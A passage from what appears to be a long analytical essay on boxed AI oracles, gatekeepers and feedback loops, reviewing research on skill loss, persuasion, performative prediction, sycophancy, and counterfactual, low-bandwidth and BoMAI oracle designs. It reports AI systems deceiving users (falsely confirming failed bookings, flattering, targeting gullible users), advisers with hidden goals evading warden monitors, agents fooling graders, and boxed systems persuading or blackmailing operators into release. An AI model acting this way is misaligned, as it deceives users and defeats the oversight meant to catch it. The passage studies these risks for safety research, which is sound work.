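A gatekeeper who relies on a system may also lose the skill she needs to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work.

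Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with others performed without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

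The weakness is the before-and-after design. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal changes or other trends over those months could also explain some of the fall. The link between AI exposure and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could only adjust for what they had measured. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises interpreting the finding cautiously.

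A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It examined the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures. Six doctors are too few to be conclusive, but both results could be correct if the software teaches beginners where to look and lets experienced doctors look less carefully.

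Even if the Polish result is right, hospitals might be better off with AI. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites multiple randomised trials in which doctors found more adenomas with the software running. A hospital can respond to lost skill by leaving the software on, but a gatekeeper can't do the same, because she needs her own judgement most when the system she is checking is wrong.

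### Remedies and where they fail

Limiting the length and speed of messages is the easiest remedy, and the 2026 persuasion trials directly support it. The limit gives readers fewer claims to judge and more time to think about each one. But the restricted AI in the trials was still as persuasive as a coached debater. The limit is also useless when an answer has to be long. A 50-word diagnosis, for example, leaves out most of the reasoning an engineer would want to check.

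Several readers should be harder to persuade than one, but how much harder depends on the voting rule. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a position before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three readers independently has a 48% chance of giving in. If approval takes two votes, the group gives in 47% of the time, so the extra readers add almost no protection. If all three must agree, the figure falls to 11%. The stricter rule also blocks more sound answers. If each reader independently approves 90% of them, all three approve only 73%.

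These calculations fail if the readers are not independent. They may have the same training, find the same argument convincing or defer to the most senior person in the room. A system that can write to each of them separately could also tell each one that the others have agreed. In 2002, Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers as a possible variation on his experiment, but left the testing to others.

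A second AI system can check the first. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with a *warden*, a model that reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it detects manipulation, but can't block anything. Although the warden was a weaker model than the adviser, it reduced the success rate of advisers with a hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. In the file-access task, the rate fell by 39 percentage points. In the hiring task, it fell by only 19, too little for the researchers to rule out chance.

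The warden also raised false alarms, and honest advisers' success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Some participants gave up a good choice because the warden flagged it, so a warden can replace one form of automation bias with another. A gatekeeper would also be uncomfortable with a failure rate of 30.4%. In simulations with AI models instead of human users, a stronger warden did slightly better than a weak one, with hidden goals succeeding 10.8% of the time rather than 13.5%.

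A more basic problem is that both systems may make the same mistake, as Mythos 5 and one of Anthropic's monitors did. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong proposed a related check in which people put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. The oracles would have to be really different, but the summer's incidents showed that models from two developers can go wrong in the same way.

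Testing an answer before relying on it avoids most of these difficulties, because the result of a test doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the answer convincing. Armstrong suggested asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. People have to pick the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the questions that will be checked. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the oracle's answers are wrong.

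A single lie could still get through. If an oracle gives 10,000 answers and only one is false, checking 1,000 at random has a 10% chance of including it. That may be acceptable when each answer decides one batch of castings, but not when one wrong answer could be catastrophic. Armstrong's method also excludes questions that nobody could solve alone, which are the ones for which people would most want a superhuman system. The same random checks might help engineers keep their skills, if they diagnose the selected faults before looking at the model's answer. But someone would have to keep paying for that work even if it found nothing for years.

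When people test an invention they could not have produced themselves, they can check only the effects they think to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare confirming that such an invention does what it should, and nothing else, to understanding a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick their customers. The plant's problem is much easier, but its checks can also miss effects. If running the furnace cooler also makes some parts fail after three years in a car, counting cracked castings at the end of a shift won't reveal it.

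## How do people and the systems they consult change each other?

Even if the gatekeeper resists all persuasion, avoids automation bias and passes on only honest, correct answers, those answers still change the plant, and next spring's records will reflect the changes. The model's output then affects its later input, even though information leaves the box only through the screen and enters it only on the drive.

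*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome being predicted. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. Traffic forecasts also change which roads people take, and predicted share prices affect what traders buy.

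### A forecast that raises demand

Suppose the casting company asks its model to forecast how many parts customers will order next quarter. When the forecast is high, the company builds up more stock, which shortens delivery times and attracts orders. On average, customers order 10,000 parts plus half the forecast.

The company starts with a forecast of zero and builds no stock, so orders average 10. After training on those orders, the model forecasts 10. The company builds stock to match, and orders rise to 15. The next two rounds of retraining give forecasts of 15 and 17.5. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20, where the forecast equals the average orders that follow from it, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

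The result depends on how strongly orders respond to the forecast. The table shows what happens if the factor of one half is larger.

| Round of retraining | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 40 | 81.25 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 131.9 |

If the factor is *a*, each new forecast is 10 plus *a* times the old one. When *a* is between −1 and 1, the forecasts approach 10/(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1, they move further from that value each time, until the plant runs out of capacity or customers. When *a* is negative, a high forecast lowers the actual outcome, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy. The forecasts then alternate between too high and too low, and the swings grow if *a* is below −1.

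*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a form of retraining that prevents large jumps from one model to the next. Smaller steps can stabilize a forecast that keeps overshooting in both directions. They would not help the company if its factor were 1.5, because every step would still raise the forecast.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a piece of data Z, and E is an average. They define two goals:

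- A model is *stable* if θ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] on data from D(θ_stable), the data that the stable model itself produces. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is *optimal* if θ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] on data from D(θ), so that each candidate faces the data it would produce.

They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the demand example ε is 0.5, and the forecasts converge.

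Without such a condition, there may be no stable model. Suppose every driver avoids a road when an app forecasts a jam and takes it when the app forecasts clear traffic. Their response makes each forecast false, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever.

The company's forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, as long as the forecast affects the average number of orders but not how much they vary. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin, the stable forecast differs from the optimal one. The same example can describe a loan. The borrower's chance of repaying is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%, because the bank offers better terms to people it expects to repay.

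A forecast of 75% is stable because it raises the chance of repayment by five points, to 75%. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance only to 76.7%. That forecast is too optimistic, but its average squared error is 0.1833, the lowest possible. The error is lower because the exaggeration makes repayment more likely, and an outcome is easier to predict when it is closer to certain.

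This borrower benefits from the exaggeration. But for someone who starts with a 30% chance of repaying, the optimal forecast is too low. It is 16.7%, compared with a stable forecast of 25%, and it pushes the real chance down to 23.3%. The bank's model would score better by making a struggling borrower slightly more likely to default.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal, and developed methods for seeking the optimum directly. These methods help a decision maker who wants the smallest error, but neither definition includes what a borrower cares about, which is the loan.

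### When a harmful prediction looks accurate

A single prediction model can do harm and still look accurate, even if it is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of its side effects, the hospital decides to reserve the treatment for the patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner.

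Fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, and they die sooner than before. Invented numbers show why nobody might notice, assuming that equal numbers of patients have each kind of tumour:

| Policy | Six-month survival, slow tumours | Six-month survival, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
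| Treat only slow tumours | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the gap between the groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model had improved, even though 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died within six months.

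Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. If doctors use a model to identify people at high risk of a heart attack and give them preventive drugs that work, many of the predicted heart attacks never occur. The model then looks less accurate because it helped prevent them, and a hospital might withdraw it for that reason.

A second common check is whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes it predicts at 30% happen 30% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it makes no difference to patients. Either treatment stays the same, or it changes only for people on whom it has no effect. Their proofs cover only a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, they found harmful models of this kind without assuming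 extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

The damage can last longer when hospitals learn from the results. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. A model might exclude stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO because it puts their chance of survival below 10%. Their survival may then worsen because they no longer receive it. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it has stopped offering them the treatment.

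*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. People have to believe the prediction (credibility) and act on it (employment), the outcome has to depend on what they do (employment sensitivity), and the predicted outcome has to come about (realisation). None of these conditions requires the predictor to want anything, so a printed table of survival rates could meet all four.

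### How training can produce influence that nobody intended

Unlike a paper table, an AI system can learn from its effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system rewarded for predicting what people will click can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. A news service could make its users more predictable by feeding their existing interests until they click on little else, or by driving away readers with unpredictable tastes.

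The incentive may exist without affecting the system if the training method gives the system no way to discover the benefit. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*, and they built a very small test to find out when it stays hidden. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each if the learner ignored its own influence on them. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would stop varying at the next step and become perfectly predictable.

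Learners passed the test under ordinary training, which corrected them after each error but did not reward them when a bad prediction made a later task easier. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This comparison includes performance on the later, easier steps, so it favours learners that happened to make their own task easier. Many learners then failed the test, even though the researchers had not changed the goal.

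Something similar could happen with boxed models. Suppose a company runs ten copies of its model at ten plants, and after a year it keeps the one with the fewest wrong forecasts. That copy may be the best forecaster, or its advice may have led its plant to make the same part from the same alloy every day, which made forecasting easier.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made users' interests change sooner, faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, it can't show how often this happens in reality. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. Moving them worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

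Approval is even easier to influence than accuracy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of travelling.

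In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these habits, it learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would have looked reassuring. The chatbot also often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

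Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Other language models simulated the users, and some of these simulated users rated advice unrealistically. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how common it is in products.

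### Flattery in a released product

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. OpenAI released the update to the public on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

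According to OpenAI's explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI said its changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company decided to release it because of favourable results from trials with users.

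Those trials compared users of the new model with users of the old one, which is normally a good way to measure an effect. They failed here because the company measured the wrong outcome. It measured what users liked, and users liked the flattery.

User ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's choices between answers become the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence as mostly observational, which leaves unclear whether sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one team found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) investigates the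 source by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training, for instance by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

The origin of sycophancy affects which remedies will work. If models learn to agree with users from ordinary human writing, keeping user ratings out of training will not remove the tendency. The extent of the problem is clearer than its origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a test in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. When presented with moral conflicts, the models agreed with whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

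People also change in response to the AI systems they consult. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. The study found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. If developers train the next model on that preference, it may flatter users more.

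### Small biases that grow

A feedback loop can amplify an error that nobody wants, unlike flattery, which depends on what people want to hear. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. They then trained an image-recognition system on the answers and had 50 new people work alongside it.

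| Who judged the faces | Sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI after training on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before meeting the AI | 49.9% |
| New group, last block of trials with the AI | 61.4% |

People in the new group gave their own answer to each set before they saw the AI's, so they weren't copying it. They had learned to see the faces as sadder. When the researchers replaced the AI with people at the middle stage, the bias did not grow.

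The AI amplified the bias because its training labels were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% of them say "sad", a system does best by answering "sad" every time, which makes it right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the AI on such labels, it did this. When the labels were almost all correct but had the same slight bias toward "sad", the AI's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A system that learns from careful records is therefore less likely to exaggerate their errors than one that learns from hurried guesses.

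People's beliefs about the AI mattered too. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. People who believed the AI's answers came from a person still became more biased, but less so.

In a separate test, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these images, people picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

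Glickman and Sharot also found a helpful version of the same effect. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm influenced people just as strongly, but they underestimated its influence.

In the face experiment, the bias grew from about 3 points to about 11 in one pass through the loop. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would behave like the demand forecast with a factor above 1. The researchers did not train a second AI on the new group's answers, so they didn't test this. They also don't know how long the change in people lasts.

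### Signs of influence in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, released in January 2026, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions studied such influence in ordinary use by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They counted a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions went against their values. Losing a skill did not count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered.

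A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

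About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

Usually a user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it with words like "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", and the user came back with a larger one. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs itself. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages to users' partners or relatives, which the users apparently sent word for word.

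In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values. Some regretted messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

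Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell well below average when people showed signs of regretting what they had done, but stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief. Developers therefore cannot rely on ratings to detect harms that users have not noticed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model used in training would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such answers and had a standard Anthropic reward model choose from up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer. Training Claude on this reward would therefore neither strongly encourage the behaviour nor reliably discourage it.

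The study covers only Claude and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over months. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. The models may have changed, or different people may have left ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs without Claude.

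### What a box can do about the loop

Containment cannot break a feedback loop that runs through the channels it permits. Suppose a company doubles its orders because of a contained system's forecast, and the order book then goes back to the system on a drive. The forecast is a single number and the order book is an ordinary record, so thicker walls or a slower screen would change neither.

The operators of the box control what comes back in. They can keep users' ratings out of training, or leave the model unchanged for a year so that it cannot learn from its effects. But an unchanged model still affects people, as the radiotherapy model does, and it gradually goes out of date. Operators can also withhold information about individual users from the model, which would make it harder to single out gullible users, although people reveal a lot about themselves in their questions.

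*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and separating out cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated a patient despite a bad one. A box makes this record-keeping easier, because all the advice passes through one screen and operators can record which decisions followed it. But as more decisions follow the advice, fewer unaffected records remain to learn from.

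Operators can create such records by leaving some decisions without advice. Suppose the casting company has many sales regions, each of which responds to forecasts as described earlier. The model forecasts 20 orders for every region, but the company builds stock in only half of them, chosen at random. Orders average 20 in the regions where it acts on the forecast and 10 in the others. Acting on the forecast therefore added an average of 10 orders per region, half the forecast itself, and this ratio determines whether retraining stabilizes. Without the comparison regions, the company would see only that orders matched the forecast, and would conclude that the model was accurate.

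van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same design for hospitals. Researchers would give the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compare how long patients live with how long other caregivers' patients live. In the invented radiotherapy figures, six-month survival would be 42.5% with the model and 50% without it. The harm that a rising AUC conceals would then be plain. A before-and-after comparison would be less reliable, for the same reasons as in the Polish colonoscopy study.

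The comparison works only if the advice does not reach the second group. Engineers who have followed the model for a year will take what they learned to the production line that is supposed to run without it, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants carried the AI's bias into their own answers. If quick deliveries in one region draw customers away from another, the difference in orders will exaggerate the effect of the forecast. When the advice is good, the comparison group also misses its benefit, which is far more serious for a patient than for a batch of castings.

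A comparison group can also provide the score that a model learns from. If the company grades its forecasts only in regions where nobody acted on them, the model can't improve its score by pushing orders up or down. The counterfactual oracle, a design that rewards a system only for answers nobody has read, works on the same principle.

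## Can a system be designed to answer without trying to influence anyone?

A box limits how a system can influence people, but it doesn't remove any reason the system has to do so. Some researchers try to remove that reason by designing the system's rewards or training so that it gains nothing from influencing its readers. If they succeeded, the engineers at the casting plant could let their model write a full page of advice with less worry that it was also trying to influence them.

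### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping earns it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If people switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would have no incentive to manipulate them, but it would also have no incentive to be right.

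Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, and S is the score. I_E is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. S must be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle gets the best average score by reporting its expected value of F. A penalty equal to the squared error works. Since only hidden answers count toward the score, the best answer is the average value F would have if nobody read the answer.

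In the earlier example of the casting company's demand forecast, orders are 10,000 parts plus half the forecast. Suppose 1 forecast in 100 stays hidden, and the company builds no stock when it has no forecast. The table compares two answers, in thousands of parts. It leaves out random variation in orders, since that would not change which answer is better.

| Forecast | Orders if the company reads it | Orders if it stays hidden | Penalty when published forecasts count | Average penalty for a counterfactual oracle |
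|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary oracle does best with a forecast of 20, which comes true because the company acts on it. A counterfactual oracle does best with 10, because a forecast of 20 would be wrong by 10 when the answer is hidden. That squared error of 100, with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, averages 1. The oracle would also gain nothing by persuading the engineers to release it. In 99 cases out of 100, it is already off when they read its message, and in the remaining case the automatic system scores the message as a terrible forecast.

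*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming causes and effects. No arrow runs from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. The design also puts no limit on the length of an answer, and people can ask several questions at once and add up the scores.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people nearly always read it. If the company builds stock to match a forecast of 10 orders, customers order 15. The company has to work out how its own stock affects orders before it can use the forecast.

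Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read it, a company's profit was 70% of its hidden-prediction profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions stayed hidden, but its error never fell to zero when people read them. For the most profitable company, a correct prediction of 25 for the hidden case would lead to a profit of 32.5 if people read it. The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It does not test whether a capable system would give up manipulation, because this network had no way to manipulate anyone.

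Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from hidden answers. A company that asks for one forecast a quarter and hides 1 in 100 would wait an average of 25 years for a score. If it asked for a separate forecast for each of 400 sales regions, it would get about four scores a quarter.

### Questions a counterfactual oracle cannot answer

An automatic system must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. This is possible for answers about share prices and order books, but not for much of what people want from a boxed AI. If the engineers ask for the design of a new furnace and the design stays hidden, nobody builds the furnace and there is nothing to measure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Likewise, the plant could ask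 whether running the furnace twelve degrees cooler would stop the cracks, but it would have to commit to trying the lower temperature before seeing the answer.

The design works better for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. Suppose an oracle predicts three furnace accidents next year, the engineers make repairs and no accident happens. An oracle rewarded for matching the actual outcome would lose points for this useful warning, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

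However, a hidden answer may contain a warning that people need. If 1 in 100 answers were hidden, a plant that asked 500 safety questions would lose about five. It could not recover them by asking another oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning. People then receive every answer, but they depend on that imaginary world being accurate.

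The most serious objection is that an answer could manipulate the automatic system that scores it. People never see a hidden answer, but the scorer does, and the argument fails if the scorer can be manipulated. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a grader worked so that they could fool it, so designers need to build the scorer to resist manipulation. A program that only compares two numbers is the most likely to succeed. The oracle must also be unable to tell in advance whether its answer will stay hidden. Otherwise, it would have a reason to be accurate only when nobody was going to read the answer.

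### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list that they have checked in advance. Armstrong's earlier work had already made clear the value and limits of such lists. This design adds the rule that the oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. If later rewards counted too, the oracle could give a series of answers that were each safe but together led to its release.

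Suppose the plant lists five suppliers and asks whose alloy will crack least in next month's tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of options and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one once the results are in. Naming the best of the five earns 1, the second best earns 0.75 and the worst earns nothing.

This works because the oracle's answer doesn't affect how strong the alloys are. If the plant instead asked which supplier would sell it the most alloy next month, and then bought from whichever one the oracle named, every answer would be correct because it would decide the outcome it appeared to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. Checking this requires predicting how people will react to each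 answer, which may be as hard as the original question.

Some questions have no answer that people can look up afterwards. If a funder asks which research project will succeed and then supports only that one, there is nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice does. The funder then has to pay for a project it might not have chosen. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow the funder's judgement of "better" to be entirely subjective, which weakens the design because the oracle gains by choosing the project that will impress the funder most.

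### A sealed room with the operator inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove a system's motive to influence the outside world. Their design puts the computer and its operator in a sealed room. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero reward.

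The system is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is *myopic* because it chooses its actions only to increase the reward of the current episode. In an episode of ten steps worth up to 1 each, a system that persuades the operator to leave after six steps gives up to four points away. Its words can affect the outside world once the operator has left, but by then the episode's rewards are fixed, so a plan to gain money or power outside would not increase its reward.

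The room only has to stop the answer's effects from reaching the system while it can still earn reward, and the answer can leave after that. This is easier than containing a hostile system indefinitely, although covert channels still matter while the door is closed.

One difficulty is that the system has to learn how its rewards work. It might form the theory that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, even if someone changes that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits past experience as well as the true one does. Under this theory, the system could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would eventually alter the number.

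Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra units make a theory's starting weight 1,024 times smaller. A theory in which outside events affect the reward has to represent the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

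Their safety theorem says that, with a severe enough penalty, it becomes as likely as anyone wishes that the system will eventually plan only with *benign* theories. In a benign theory, an episode's rewards do not depend on anything that its actions cause outside the room. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories that the system considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
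- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues support the memory assumption with evidence that the more successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. Those programs are only loosely analogous to a system modelling the entire world. Another of their theorems addresses usefulness by showing that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the system's actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

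The safety theorem guarantees only that the system will "eventually" be safe, with no date by which this happens. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system should learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. They hope engineers will copy its safety features in practical systems.

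#### How outside data could enter the room

According to a follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the operator can leave and return between episodes but not during them. An engineer could therefore collect the furnace records, bring them into the room and type them in. If the model also needed last year's invoices, it would have to wait for the next episode.

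A one-way link into the room would be faster and would still let nothing out, but it would undermine the argument about memory. With live data arriving, even the true theory would have to track the outside world during an episode, so a memory penalty would separate it less cleanly from the dangerous theories. A stored copy of the data inside the room would avoid this problem.

The timing of the reward causes a greater loss. A counterfactual oracle gets its score after events have shown whether it was right, but BoMAI's operator must give the reward before leaving the room to try what it proposed. This gives the system an incentive to be convincing, and Cohen and colleagues accept that correctness is rewarded only as far as the operator can recognise it. They reply that such deception is not dangerous and that people can correct it by trial and error. When a proposal proves faulty, a team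 can return, ask for the best argument against the next one, and judge better each time.

That reply works for a batch of castings, where a mistake soon shows. It works less well for a plan whose faults appear only after people have built something they cannot undo. The system would have had a motive to hide the fault, even though it had no motive to cause the harm.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss the worry that the system could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless it received a high reward. They reply that the system can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

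### Scientist AI

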